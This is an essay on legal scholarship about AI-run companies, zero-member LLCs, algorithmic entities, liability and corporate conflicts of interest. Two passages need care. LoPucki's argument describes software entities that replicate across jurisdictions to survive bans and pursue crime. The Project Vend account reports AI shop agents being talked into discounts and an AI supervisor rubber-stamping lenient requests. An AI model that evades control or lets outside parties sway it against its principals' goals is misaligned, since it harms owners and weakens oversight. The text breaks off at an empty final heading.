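# How legal scholars received Armour and Eidenmüller's "Self-Driving Corporations?"

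## What Armour and Eidenmüller argued

In *Self-Driving Corporations?*, the University of Oxford law professors John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller (2020) considered how artificial intelligence (AI) might change company law. They argued that software could one day replace a company's human directors. Company law would then focus less on keeping managers loyal to shareholders and more on protecting people whom the company might injure. The essay was published in the *Harvard Business Law Review*. An earlier version appeared in August 2019 in the European Corporate Governance Institute's working paper series.

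The argument assumes some basic company law. Legal personhood is the capacity to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in one's own name. A company has it, so a supplier contracts with the company and not with each of its shareholders. Limited liability means that the company's creditors can claim the company's assets but not the shareholders' own. Armour, Hansmann and colleagues (2017), in *Foundations of Corporate Law*, explain that limited liability is attractive because investors who can lose only what they put in can spread their money over many firms without watching each one closely. They defend the rule for creditors who deal with the company by contract and can adjust their terms, but write that the same reasons generally do not extend to a third party whom the company injures through negligence.

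The shareholders of a corporation elect a board of directors, which hires the top managers, monitors them and approves the larger decisions. Agency costs are the losses that occur when the people who run a company serve their own interests instead of the owners'. The limited liability company, or LLC, is a more flexible American type of company. Its owners set most of its rules in an operating agreement and can choose not to have a board.

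On the usual account, company law exists mainly to help investors and managers keep such costs down, while other laws, which bind everyone alike, deal with harm to society at large. Armour and Eidenmüller asked how much of that account would still hold for a self-driving corporation, their name for a company with no human directors, where AI makes the top decisions. In a footnote they added that "self-driving" is a metaphor and that they intended no direct analogy with cars. Business writers have since used the phrase for something milder. In *The Rise of the Self-Driving Company*, which sets out the software firm Replit's vision, Masad (2026) uses it for a company in which people remain at the top and set the direction, and AI agents carry out the work.

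### The AI of 2019

Armour and Eidenmüller began by describing the technology because, they complained, much legal writing on AI made strong assumptions about what it could do. Their description, now out of date, was of the AI that firms used in 2019. This was mostly supervised learning, in which people label a large set of past cases and the software finds the pattern that best predicts the label of a new one. Citing a 2018 book by Martin Ford, they said supervised learning made up about 95 per cent of machine-learning applications.

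They argued that this limits which decisions AI can take over. Thousands of firms decide every day which sales leads to follow, so there are plenty of examples to learn from. The decision whether to buy a particular rival may come up only once, in one firm, and most decisions that reach top executives are more like that. They therefore stated flatly that "today's AI is not going to replace humans in the C-suite", meaning the chief executive and other senior officers. They reported expert estimates that artificial general intelligence (AGI), software as good as a human in every dimension of intelligence, was between a decade and two centuries away.

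Hill (2026) reported in *Small Business Owners Are Replacing Entire Teams With AI* that by late 2026 some founders managed whole teams of AI agents that oversaw all of their business operations. The startup Skyfall plans to go further by acquiring a business and putting an AI in charge, with the task of doubling its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026).

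A plan to appoint a machine doesn't show that the machine will manage well, and Hill's founders still manage their agents. But a shortage of labelled examples no longer rules out machine management, because agents built on general-purpose models can take on a task without a training set from the firm in question. The legal argument is largely unaffected, since it requires only that software can run some company without people, and Armour and Eidenmüller thought even in 2019 that this could happen sooner than AGI. Their detailed advice to boards about training data is more dated, as is their expectation that automation would begin with narrow functions and progress to broader ones.

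### From assisted managers to companies without directors

Armour and Eidenmüller first considered firms that use AI but are still run by human managers. When AI screens job applicants or monitors compliance, a firm needs fewer people for the same output, and an automated process does not cut corners for its own benefit. Agency costs in routine work should therefore fall. But people still have to choose the data, test the model and decide what it should predict, and those choices now affect the whole firm. Managers might use AI to entrench their positions, or run a surveillance algorithm in clear breach of privacy rules. Armour and Eidenmüller concluded that total agency costs may not fall but "just change shape".

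Armour and Eidenmüller called the management of these choices data governance. Some of the choices are technical. A firm can tune a screening tool so that nearly everything it flags is relevant, but it will then miss some relevant cases. If the firm tunes the tool to miss almost nothing, it will get more false alarms. The better setting depends on how the firm uses the tool. Other choices concern the firm's aims. A model can predict only what someone can measure, so share prices and turnover get more attention than long-term risks and harm to outsiders. They called this problem "dashboard myopia".

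The board is responsible for all this. Under the law of Delaware, the leading American state for incorporation, directors must try in good faith to maintain a reporting system that brings problems to their attention, and must act on its warnings. Armour and Eidenmüller argued that directors can do this properly only if they know the main issues of data governance. They saw a case for a separate board committee of independent directors with technical expertise. They noted that only three per cent of American public companies had a technology committee as of 2013.

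Armour and Eidenmüller argued that full automation would come first to self-driving subsidiaries, which are companies with one narrow function, owned by a parent company and run entirely by software. The software can be worse than a person at most things, as long as it is better at what the subsidiary's few decisions require. Their examples include the special-purpose companies that financial firms use to turn loans into securities, and a driverless taxi that is its own company, with an algorithm to handle orders, billing and deployment. The parent gains productivity and limits its liability. They observed that many legal systems do not require human directors.

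If algorithms manage better than people, a firm that keeps its human managers will earn less than its rivals. Armour and Eidenmüller expected this competitive pressure to force businesses, "at some point", to operate without human decision-makers wherever the law allows it. This is the most speculative step in their argument, because it depends on software running a whole company better than a board, and they had no evidence that it could. They also judged boards by profit alone in this argument, whereas Armour and colleagues had described boards as a means of protecting minority shareholders and other groups too.

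Armour and Eidenmüller argued that once software runs a company, the loyalty of managers matters less than the software's goal function, the measurable objective that people set for it. The legal scholars Luca Enriques and Dirk Zetzsche doubted in the same period that technology would eliminate conflicts of interest. German law requires the management board of a stock corporation to act in the company's best interests, and gives the board considerable discretion to decide what those are. For an algorithm, someone has to specify how much the share price counts and over what period, what else counts, and which goal gives way in a conflict. Shareholder value is easier to specify than a balance among shareholders, workers and creditors. Armour and Eidenmüller worried about how rigidly an algorithm pursues its goal, and asked whether anyone would want a self-driving corporation to run a nuclear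 power plant if its main goal were a short-term rise in its share price. Their assumption that people can specify the goal exactly in advance fits the models of 2019 better than agents that take instructions in ordinary language.

The purpose of company law would change as a result. For example, a rule requiring human directors is defensible today as part of a convenient standard form for doing business. If software could do directors' work more cheaply, the rule would raise the cost of doing business, and a legislature would keep it only to have a human in charge of oversight. Armour and Eidenmüller described this as a move from a private and facilitative conception of company law to "a more public, and regulatory" one.

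### What disappears with the directors

Limited liability encourages shareholders to take risks at other people's expense, since they keep the gains and can lose no more than their stake. One restraint is that managers may be personally liable for harm, but a company without managers lacks that restraint. As Armour and Eidenmüller put it in their own summary of *Self-Driving Corporations?*, "Without directors, oversight liability for board members can have no traction". Investors in a parent company can still sue the parent's directors for setting up a self-driving subsidiary. But a pedestrian injured by the subsidiary has no human inside it to hold responsible, which might make the arrangement appealing to a parent.

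The amount of protection lost is debatable. Directors breach Delaware's oversight duty only through a failure so gross that it calls their good faith into question, and Armour had argued elsewhere that such a duty does little to make them take compliance seriously. But directors can also be sued or prosecuted for wrongs they commit themselves, and that liability is lost too.

In an example based on the taxi fleet, with invented figures, a parent company puts each of its 100 driverless taxis into a separate company with $50,000 in assets. One taxi causes $2 million of harm. Its company is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages it owes. Without a further rule, the victims recover $50,000 and bear the other $1.95 million themselves. If a single company had owned the whole fleet, its $5 million in assets would have covered the claim.

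Owners were limiting their liability this way long before AI. In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), a man sued after a New York taxi ran him down. His complaint said that a shareholder had divided a fleet among ten companies with two cabs each, and that each cab carried only the $10,000 of insurance the law required. New York's highest court would not make the shareholder pay merely because the company's assets and insurance fell short. Judge Fuld wrote that if the required insurance was too low, the remedy lay with the legislature. Judge Keating dissented, arguing that the organisers had deliberately given the companies too little capital to avoid paying for accidents that were bound to happen.

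Hansmann and Kraakman explained the incentive in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991) with the example of a small taxi company, where each added cab is one more asset that victims of the other cabs can seize. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and reach the shareholders, but Armour and Eidenmüller thought this suitable only for abuse of the corporate form. They thought it would not deal efficiently with ordinary algorithmic failure, their term for an unlawful act triggered by an algorithm that causes physical or financial harm. With AI, the victim also loses the option Walkovszky had of suing the driver.

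### The proposed remedies

In many countries, anyone who meets a fixed list of conditions may register a company. Armour and Eidenmüller wanted to keep this system but add a condition for companies under algorithmic control. The founders would have to declare that the company's goals fall within a range the law permits, and the company would have to stay within that range or face winding-up and removal from the register. Armour and Eidenmüller rejected letting registrars admit only companies they found socially acceptable. They argued that founders could not predict the registrars' decisions, so some risky but profitable ventures would never start, and that officials might restrict enterprise arbitrarily, which raises a human-rights concern.

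Unlawful acts can still occur in pursuit of a permissible goal. Armour and Eidenmüller favoured strict liability for these acts, under which the company pays for the harm whether or not anyone was careless. The company chooses and deploys the algorithm and profits from it, so it can usually prevent failures more cheaply than anyone else, including the firm that sold it the software. A negligence rule would leave many victims with nothing and require courts to define careful use of an algorithm. It also would not discourage a company from carrying on a dangerous activity too often, as long as it did so carefully. Armour and Eidenmüller accepted that strict liability weakens the incentive to innovate and left each country to strike its own balance. But they opposed a defence, familiar from European product liability law, for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, because they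 thought it turned strict liability back into negligence.

Strict liability alone does not help the victims in the taxi example, because the company owes them $2 million but has only $50,000. Armour and Eidenmüller thought it neither realistic nor sensible to address this by making every company start with a great deal of capital. Losses will have reduced the capital by the time creditors need it, and a very high minimum keeps new firms out. In the example, requiring $2 million for each taxi would tie up $200 million across the fleet to cover accidents that most of the taxis will never have.

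Armour and Eidenmüller preferred compulsory liability insurance, with a legal minimum of cover that could vary by line of business. If the taxi company carries $1 million of cover, the victims recover $1.05 million. They expected private insurers to price each company's risk better than a government agency would, and safer companies would pay lower premiums. A registrar could refuse to register a company that had no proof of cover. The level of the minimum matters because companies with limited liability tend to buy too little insurance. An underwriter at the insurer Aetna told Hansmann and Kraakman in 1990 that about a third of its ordinary business policies limited cover to roughly $300,000 per accident, and another third to roughly $500,000. Premiums would also be hard to set, since insurers had no record of claims against companies without human managers.

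The main alternative is to remove limited liability for claims by victims of accidents and other wrongs. Under unlimited pro rata liability, each shareholder pays a share of the shortfall equal to their share of the company. If the taxi company has no insurance, an outside investor who owns 10 per cent of it owes $195,000 of the $1.95 million shortfall. Under the joint and several liability that partners bear, a victim could demand the whole $1.95 million from that investor. Hansmann and Kraakman preferred the pro rata rule because it suits companies whose shares trade freely. They argued that limited liability lets a business attract investment even when it costs society more than it is worth, because its victims in effect subsidise it.

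Armour and Eidenmüller found the case for pro rata liability convincing but hesitated to adopt it, because limited liability helps firms raise money for risky innovation, including AI, and because owners can hide behind chains of foreign companies until nobody can find a shareholder able to pay. They preferred compulsory insurance, which avoids the problem of finding such a shareholder. Hansmann and Kraakman had preferred pro rata liability, expecting shareholders with their own wealth at stake to make sure the company bought enough insurance. LoPucki, in *Against Limited Liability*, objects that pro rata liability would take thousands of lawsuits to enforce, and proposes making whoever controls the company liable instead.

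These practical objections are weak when the company is a taxi subsidiary with one known, solvent parent. The parent holds all the shares, so it owes the whole shortfall and the victims need to sue only once. The objections are much stronger for an independent self-driving corporation with thousands of scattered investors. If a company had no shareholders at all, nobody would be liable under the pro rata rule.

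## Can a company legally exist with no human in control?

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that American law already allows a company with no owners. He noted that a program can hold bitcoins without a bank account, so it can charge customers and pay bills. It could run a network of vending machines by paying people to stock them. But software is not a legal person, so it cannot own the machines or sue a supplier. An LLC can do both, so Bayern proposed putting the program in control of one.

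### Bayern's technique

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, set out the method in four steps. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member, or owner. The founder then adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC will act as the software determines, transfers to the LLC any equipment and intellectual property that belong to the system, and withdraws. This leaves a zero-member LLC, a legal person with no owners whose operating agreement requires it to follow the software.

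An LLC's owners may use its operating agreement to choose almost any way of making the company's decisions, including a computer program, as long as someone can prove to a court what the program decided. Bayern, Burri and colleagues, in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, called this the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle". The program does not have to be intelligent and could be a simple escrow agent, which holds money until certain conditions are met. The company would need some way to respond to a lawsuit, since it could otherwise lose by default, and Bayern suggested keeping a lawyer on retainer with the power only to defend it. The legal scholar Lauren Scholz had raised the possibility that an agreement to follow an algorithm whatever it decides is too vague to enforce. Bayern replied that courts enforce much vaguer contracts, and that the founder can make the agreement as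 definite as necessary.

### Does an LLC without members have to dissolve?

The founder's withdrawal is the controversial step. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern read this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change, because it is not on the Act's list of rules that founders cannot change. He acknowledged that the omission might be an oversight, but the official comment on a 2013 revision supports his reading. It treats the events that dissolve an LLC as default rules, except for dissolution by a court or the state. New York's statute gives an LLC without members 180 days, or another period set by the operating agreement.

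Bayern's main critic was Matthew Scherer, who argued in a series of blog posts and a 2019 article in the *Nevada Law Journal* that courts would not let such a company continue. By Bayern's account, Scherer relied heavily on definitions. New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so Scherer concluded that it stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. He also thought courts would reject Bayern's result as absurd. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki 2018) cited Scherer's posts and called Bayern's claim about memberless LLCs questionable.

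In his 2019 reply, Bayern pointed out that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute lets an LLC survive for a time without members. Virginia lets people form an LLC before it has any members and sets no default time limit for finding one. Even after dissolution, an LLC can still sue and be sued while someone winds up its affairs, which may take years.

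To answer the charge of absurdity, Bayern imagined a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC and go to court. Bayern asked what the court could sensibly order, since it would be odd to return the house to a seller who has already been paid, and the neighbours have suffered no legal wrong.

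Bayern has the stronger argument about definitions. But his examples of memberless LLCs mostly involve temporary gaps in ownership, such as a "shelf" company waiting for its first owner, and he accepted that these differ from a company meant to run without owners indefinitely. The house example gives a court good reason not to undo the sale, but less reason to let the company continue afterwards. Bayern was also predicting what courts would do, and he cited no case in which a court had upheld a company of this kind.

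In his other answer, the founder creates two LLCs whose operating agreements both defer to the software. The founder makes each LLC a member of the other, then withdraws from both. Each still has one member, so the 90-day rule never applies. Corporation statutes restrict voting by cross-held shares because directors could otherwise use them to keep themselves in office. LLC statutes generally have no such restriction, and these two LLCs would not need to vote anyway, since their operating agreements settle how they act. LoPucki had doubts about memberless LLCs but accepted that this version works.

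A founder could also keep human members but make them powerless. In Bayern's example, an LLC has 1,000 members who barely know one another, and any new decision needs the consent of 990. The founder pays 20 of them to vote against everything. At most 980 can then agree, so the members can never overrule the software. Scherer's point about definitions does not apply here, because the LLC still has members.

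German lawyers have argued about the memberless company since 1915. The prevailing view is that one can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves. One objection is that a company with no members has nobody to make its decisions. Bayern and colleagues thought this objection much less persuasive once software can make those decisions. Bayern's argument does not depend on German law. One permissive American state would probably be enough, because American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its internal organisation.

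### Useful businesses or a danger?

LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave the name "algorithmic entity" to a legal entity controlled by software rather than by a person. Someone may have written the software, but nobody can change it anymore. LoPucki argued that such entities would make AI more dangerous and would do best in crime, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people.

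LoPucki argued that part of the danger is that a company gives software a lawful identity that businesses are used to dealing with. Without a company, a program that extorts bitcoins cannot easily use them to lease an office or open a bank account. It could pretend to be a person, but someone might discover the fraud at any time. LoPucki added that a company would give software constitutional rights, including the right to spend money on political campaigns. Bayern had set constitutional rights aside and claimed only the basic powers of legal personhood.

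Bayern had argued in 2015 that such companies add little risk, because software can already do most of these things with the help of one willing person. LoPucki replied that this person is a restraint, because almost anyone would refuse to do some things, and the police can arrest a person who does them. Software has no such limits unless someone builds them in, and it can copy itself into new companies. LoPucki imagined ten jurisdictions that are each 90 per cent likely to ban algorithmic entities, and wrote that an entity with a copy in each could be expected to survive in one. That is an average, and if the ten decisions were independent, there would still be about a 35 per cent chance that all ten jurisdictions banned them and no copy survived.

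Bayern thought these companies could be useful, and suggested that vending machines with no owner could charge less because they would not have to make a profit. Bayern and colleagues described a wealthy founder who wants to preserve a digital archive forever and trusts software more than future trustees to do it. They took no position on whether such arrangements are desirable.

In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, Bayern also doubted that anyone could clearly distinguish companies with no human in control from ordinary ones. He suggested that conventional businesses "may simply be a quaint form of artificial intelligence", since they too run on procedures that no single person controls. He saw little difference between an LLC with no members and an LLC in which one person has a formal power to change the operating agreement.

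Bayern's own article from the same year suggests that having one remaining member does make a difference. He called such an LLC "fragile" because that member could rewrite the agreement at any time and take the profits. LoPucki is right that the difference matters, because a member with that power could also stop the software if it were causing harm.

The rest of LoPucki's case is weaker. He quoted Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking on the risks of advanced AI, but their warnings were not about company law. Human criminals already hide behind anonymous companies, and LoPucki accepted that software could do massive damage without a company. Bayern noted that the state can still regulate, sue or dissolve an LLC run by software, and that a designer who carelessly releases a dangerous system may be personally liable. LoPucki answered that a designer who set only a general goal, such as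 maximising profit, might escape conviction for the software's crimes because prosecutors could not prove intent.

LoPucki also disagreed with Bayern about how easily a legislature could stop the practice. Bayern had written in 2015 that legislatures could simply amend their LLC statutes, but LoPucki thought competition for registrations made this nearly impossible. A company can register in one place and do business in another, and the law where it registered still governs its internal organisation. Governments earn fees from registrations, and these fees provided more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005. If one state banned algorithmic entities, founders would register elsewhere and existing entities could move.

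Enforcement would also be difficult, because officials who do not know who controls a company cannot tell whether anyone does. LoPucki described an experiment in which the researcher J. C. Sharman approached 54 firms that set up companies for clients and asked each to form one for him without certified proof of his identity. Of the 45 that gave valid replies, 17 were willing to do so.

This is good evidence that a ban in one state would achieve little, but weaker evidence that governments acting together could not enforce one. LoPucki noted that European Union countries had begun to require companies to disclose the people who ultimately own them, despite the same competition.

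### How Armour and Eidenmüller used this work

In their introduction, Armour and Eidenmüller give LoPucki's phrase "threat to humanity" as an example of the hyperbole surrounding AI. Their footnotes cite him for narrower legal points, including the difficulty of tracing a company's owners. They also cite Bayern and his co-authors for an overview of the many legal systems that do not require human directors.

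Armour and Eidenmüller gave Delaware and the Cayman Islands as examples. Section 141(b) of Delaware's corporation statute requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. But under section 141(a), the board manages the company "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or in the company's certificate of incorporation, the founding document filed with the state. Armour and Eidenmüller wrote that "on one reading" this allows a company to have no board, in which case the rule about directors would not matter. They took this reading from LoPucki, who disagreed with Bayern's earlier view that the requirement for human directors made a self-running corporation impossible.

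LoPucki tested whether Delaware would charter a corporation without a board. He formed BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate stated that an LLC would manage it instead, and Delaware's Secretary of State granted the charter. The registry will therefore accept such a document, but a court could still disagree about what the statute allows. Because LoPucki put an LLC in charge, he did not test a company run by software.

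The Cayman Islands rule is simpler. According to Armour and Eidenmüller, Cayman company law does not require any director to be a natural person, so another company can be the director. Software still could not be a director itself, because it is not a legal person. It would have to control a company that was one, and Bayern's technique could help it do that. Announcements about robot directors can be misleading. In 2014 a Hong Kong venture capital firm said it had appointed an algorithm called Vital to its board, but Vital was legally only an observer.

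Armour and Eidenmüller were closer to LoPucki on competition between governments. They expected a "race to the bottom", at least in the short run, and thought it naive to rely on countries to cooperate voluntarily. Some countries apply the law of the place from which a company is actually managed, but founders could still choose a lenient system because a company run by software can arrange to be managed from wherever it is registered. They thought binding common rules were realistic only within a body such as the European Union, and recommended that international organisations draft model laws. They advised Delaware to offer legal tools designed for AI-run businesses instead of joining the race.

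This competition is also a problem for their own remedies, since founders could avoid compulsory insurance by registering in a country that does not require it.

Bayern asked whether software can obtain the powers of a legal person under existing law, while Armour and Eidenmüller asked what company law should do once AI runs firms. Their self-driving subsidiary does not need Bayern's technique, because its parent company owns it. Even if Scherer were right that every memberless LLC had to dissolve, most of Armour and Eidenmüller's argument would still hold. Bayern's 2019 article and blog post do not cite their essay.

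### Watson's history of the company

In *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History* (2021), Susan Watson, a law professor at the University of Auckland, summarised *Self-Driving Corporations?*, considered it alongside Bayern's 2015 article, and asked whether the modern company is already an autonomous system. Watson answered that it nearly is, and that companies have been separate from human beings since the seventeenth century.

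The main example is the English East India Company. In its early decades, investors put money into separate funds that each ended after one or more voyages. A charter of 1657 required a permanent fund. Investors held shares in this fund but lost direct control of it to the company's governing committee, which could plan for the long term. In Watson's view, a modern board is in much the same position as that committee. Its members must serve the company's capital, and people in organisations often do things they would not do on their own. Watson therefore described replacing them with AI as perhaps "no more than a final small step" that would make companies neither more nor less harmful.

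The history supports Bayern's point that the law can treat a company as distinct from its owners, but it does not show that a company can do without people. The East India Company had a committee of people, whereas Armour and Eidenmüller were concerned with what happens when nobody is left in that role. Even a constrained director can refuse an order or go to prison. Watson's discussion of how organisations weaken conscience is not enough to show that removing the people would change nothing.

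Watson also cited the essay's passage on piercing the corporate veil, and asked why shareholders should be liable for harm caused by companies without human directors but not for harm caused by ordinary companies. This overstates the contrast, because courts already pierce the veil of ordinary companies. But Watson wanted to go further than the courts and make shareholders liable for harm caused by any company, whether people or algorithms run it. Armour and Eidenmüller had considered such a rule only for companies without human directors.

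## Would AI end conflicts of interest inside companies?

Watson thought that replacing directors with AI would change little about how companies behave. Enriques and Zetzsche, law professors at Oxford and the University of Luxembourg, doubted that AI would replace directors at all in the foreseeable future. They circulated a draft of *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* in 2019 and published it in the *Hastings Law Journal* in November 2020. They argued that technology cannot remove conflicts of interest from a company, because somebody still chooses the technology and may choose it to serve their own interests.

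Enriques and Zetzsche began with the example of Wells Fargo, an American bank that admitted to opening about 3.5 million accounts without its customers' knowledge. The accounts inflated the bank's earnings and share price. Laws, ethical standards and market pressure had not prevented this, so Enriques and Zetzsche asked whether software would watch managers better.

They coined the word CorpTech for the AI, data analytics, blockchains (shared records that are hard to alter) and smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically) that companies use in their governance. CorpTech includes tools for setting executives' pay, finding new directors, running shareholder votes and checking compliance. It excludes software for sales, research and production, though they admitted that the boundary is unclear. For example, a compliance tool could have caught the Wells Fargo fraud only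 with data from the sales department.

### Whom they were arguing against

In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised the habit of comparing real markets with an ideal alternative. Enriques and Zetzsche adapted his point to describe the tech nirvana fallacy, the error of comparing perfect machines with fallible humans. They attributed it to scholars they called "tech proponents". One of them, David Yermack, expected companies to post their transactions on a public blockchain, where investors could draw up the accounts themselves at any time. Assaf Hamdani and colleagues suggested that algorithms might make better governance decisions than people because they process more information and have no side interests.

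Armour and Eidenmüller are not among the tech proponents. In their draft, Enriques and Zetzsche (2019) called "self-driving corporations" an "arguably fringe phenomenon" before they introduced the tech proponents. Their footnote cited Bayern, LoPucki and the unpublished manuscript of Armour and Eidenmüller's essay. The 2020 version keeps the phrase and cites the published essay. Enriques and Zetzsche's article is therefore not a rebuttal of *Self-Driving Corporations?*, although much of its reasoning applies to such companies.

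Enriques and Zetzsche also cited the essay to support their points about the limits of machine learning, including that small firms have too little data to train a model. They borrowed its example of Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting scandal. Developers often trained compliance software on Enron's emails because they were public, but few firms communicate as Enron did. Armour and Eidenmüller in turn cited Enriques and Zetzsche's 2019 draft when discussing data governance.

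### What boards do

Enriques and Zetzsche described two functions of a board. It monitors managers by reviewing their strategy, overseeing risk and compliance, and handling matters in which their interests differ from the company's, such as their pay. It also mediates between managers and shareholders. Large investors now expect to talk to directors as well as executives. Enriques and Zetzsche cited figures from the consultancy McKinsey in which boards spent 9 per cent of their meeting time on relations with shareholders and other stakeholders in 2017, up from nothing in 2013.

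The tech proponents thought shareholders with better information could monitor companies themselves. Enriques and Zetzsche replied that companies will not publish everything, because competitors would read it too. Apple, for instance, refused to release sales figures for its watch, although investors wanted them. Index funds also have little reason to study a company before voting. If a fund pays for research and its vote raises the share price, rival funds that hold the same shares gain as much without paying.

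Activist investors, who buy shares to press for changes, have a reason to study companies. Enriques and Zetzsche used a condition to predict how many there will be. Activism pays when R > I + T + E, where R is the return from a campaign, I the cost of information, T the cost of trading and E the cost of engaging with the company. The tech proponents expected greater transparency to reduce R and so drive activists away, but technology also reduces the costs of information and trading.

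Suppose an activist campaign returns $10 million and costs $9 million, including $2 million for engagement. If technology cuts the return to $8 million and the other costs from $7 million to $4 million, the profit rises from $1 million to $2 million. Companies would then face more campaigns and have a greater need for a board to mediate. Activism therefore need not decline, although the example does not show whether returns or costs would fall more in practice.

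### Who chooses the software

Enriques and Zetzsche concluded that conflicts of interest cannot be "coded away", however good the software is. In most companies the head of technology reports to the chief executive or the finance chief, so managers have great influence over which systems the company buys. Vendors know this and design products that managers will like. A tool for setting executive pay may process all the available information perfectly and still produce the package that best suits whoever controls the process.

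Some legal scholars feared that software might worsen conflicts of interest. Experienced directors know that a chief executive selects the information they receive, and they learn to question it. They may be slower to question a report from a machine they believe is objective, even if managers chose its data.

Enriques and Zetzsche doubted that competition among vendors would solve this, even though a vendor could build a reputation for software that protects shareholders. Software markets tend to end up with a few dominant firms, and a tool made for one company depends heavily on what its managers tell the programmers. Companies would also buy the shareholder-friendly product only if the people choosing it already wanted to protect shareholders.

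Enriques and Zetzsche proposed traditional remedies. They wanted a board committee with technical knowledge to monitor the company's negotiations with programmers, review the design of the most important algorithms and perhaps have a say in what the company's own programmers earn. Technology committees already existed, but they dealt mainly with cyber-attacks and system failures. Enriques and Zetzsche did not want the committee to select the software, because independent directors know too little about daily operations. They noted that Armour and Eidenmüller had proposed a similar committee.

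They also wanted listed companies to disclose how they govern their technology, including who oversees the code and how the company pays its programmers. They opposed making companies publish the code, since rivals could copy it and outsiders could not test it properly without the company's data. They opposed a licensing system because regulators would be slow and a learning system would soon differ from the approved version.

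These proposals are modest and cheap, but Enriques and Zetzsche acknowledged that the independent directors on the committee would still get much of their information from the managers they are supposed to check.

### How far apart are the two views?

Armour and Eidenmüller expected traditional agency problems to "take a back seat" because algorithms pursue the goals set for them "precisely and thoroughly". Enriques and Zetzsche expected the same problems to persist in the choice of code.

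Armour and Eidenmüller disagree with Enriques and Zetzsche less than it seems. Armour and Eidenmüller accepted that in firms with human managers, agency costs may change form rather than fall. In 2018, Armour had also written with Enriques and two others that the incentives of those who design a firm's monitoring systems would probably matter even more in future. Enriques and Zetzsche limited their claim to companies over which people still have influence. They accepted that giving up human control to machines might solve the core problems, but added that by then humans would have "more pressing issues to worry about".

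That concession covers few companies. A parent company can replace the software of its self-driving subsidiary, and the last member of an LLC of the kind Bayern describes can rewrite the operating agreement. Only an algorithmic entity that nobody can alter would meet the condition, and even its goals would come from a founder with their own interests.

The main disagreement is about whether people can settle a company's goals in advance. Armour and Eidenmüller thought it would become possible to define a goal function precisely and treated its content mainly as a question for public policy. Enriques and Zetzsche described a company as a set of deliberately incomplete contracts. Nobody can foresee every situation, so the founders leave gaps, and managers, directors and shareholders fill them as circumstances change.

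If Enriques and Zetzsche are right, someone must be able to revise an AI board's goals, and that person has much of the power that directors have now. Their view is more convincing for an ordinary business, which may change its products or sell a division. Armour and Eidenmüller's view is plausible for a company whose only business is one taxi.

In *Distributed Ledgers, Artificial Intelligence and the Purpose of the Corporation* (2020), Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia made the related argument that decisions about how companies use these technologies must rest on an idea of corporate purpose that comes from outside the technology. He cited both works, and used Armour and Eidenmüller's essay for its account of what AI is and can do.

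### A controlling shareholder and an AI board

This example, with invented figures, shows what each view predicts. A shareholder owns 60 per cent of a manufacturer and all of a firm that supplies it with parts. Outside investors own the rest of the manufacturer. The law allows an AI board, so the shareholder picks the software vendor and sets the software's goal function. The software must maximise profit but give heavy weight to security of supply, and it counts long-standing suppliers as the most secure. It therefore keeps buying from the shareholder's firm, paying $10 million a year more than the market price.

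The supplier gains the $10 million that the manufacturer loses. The controlling shareholder bears $6 million of that loss and the outside investors bear $4 million, so the shareholder is $4 million better off each year at the outside investors' expense.

On Armour and Eidenmüller's account, one conflict is gone because the software takes nothing for itself and follows its instructions. They would look for the problem in the goal function. But security of supply is a respectable goal, so it would probably satisfy their rule that a company's goals must fall within a permitted range. Compulsory liability insurance would not help either, because it covers harm from the algorithm's unlawful acts, and the software has done what it was built to do.

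Enriques and Zetzsche's account predicts this outcome. In the abstract of their draft, they named both controlling shareholders and managers as people whose interests conflict with those of other shareholders, and in this example one of them chose the code. But their main remedy fails here because an AI board has no independent directors to sit on a technology committee, which leaves only disclosure.

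Human directors might not protect the outside investors, since the controlling shareholder can elect them. But a director can object to the contract, and may be personally liable for disloyalty. One possible advantage of an AI board is that its goal function is written down. A court might find it easier to read an instruction that favours long-standing suppliers than to determine what a director was thinking. This would help only if the investors could obtain the instruction and understand how it affects the software's decisions.

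### Can AI agents run a business?

Enriques and Zetzsche also had technical reasons for expecting boards to survive. They argued that software learns from past data, which usually don't contain the right answer to questions such as whether to enter a new market. They thought an algorithm that gives yes-or-no answers could not exercise discretion when an employee breaks the rules, and that software could not negotiate between hostile groups of shareholders. As an example of software's progress in social skills, they cited a Google assistant that booked barber's appointments.

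Much of this describes the technology of the time. Agents built on language models can now negotiate in writing and give reasons for a discretionary decision. Experiments could test whether they do so well enough to run a company.

In Project Vend, the AI developer Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. They told it to make a profit. It chose the stock, set prices, and dealt with suppliers and customers, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes at a loss and ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks worth about $15. Customers also persuaded it to give discounts, including one for Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers.

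In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, which used newer models and better tools for tracking stock and costs. The shop largely stopped losing money. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to keep the shopkeeper to its targets. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the new agent approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Checking prices and delivery times before the shopkeeper made an offer was more useful.

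A shop in an office is very different from a listed company, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger than those in the trial. The software improved enough within a year that the case for human boards should not rest on what it cannot do. But the trial also supports the argument about conflicts of interest. An AI supervisor was a poor check on an AI shopkeeper with similar weaknesses, and customers who had no part in choosing the software still influenced it for their own benefit.

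### Do AI agents pursue the goals they are given?

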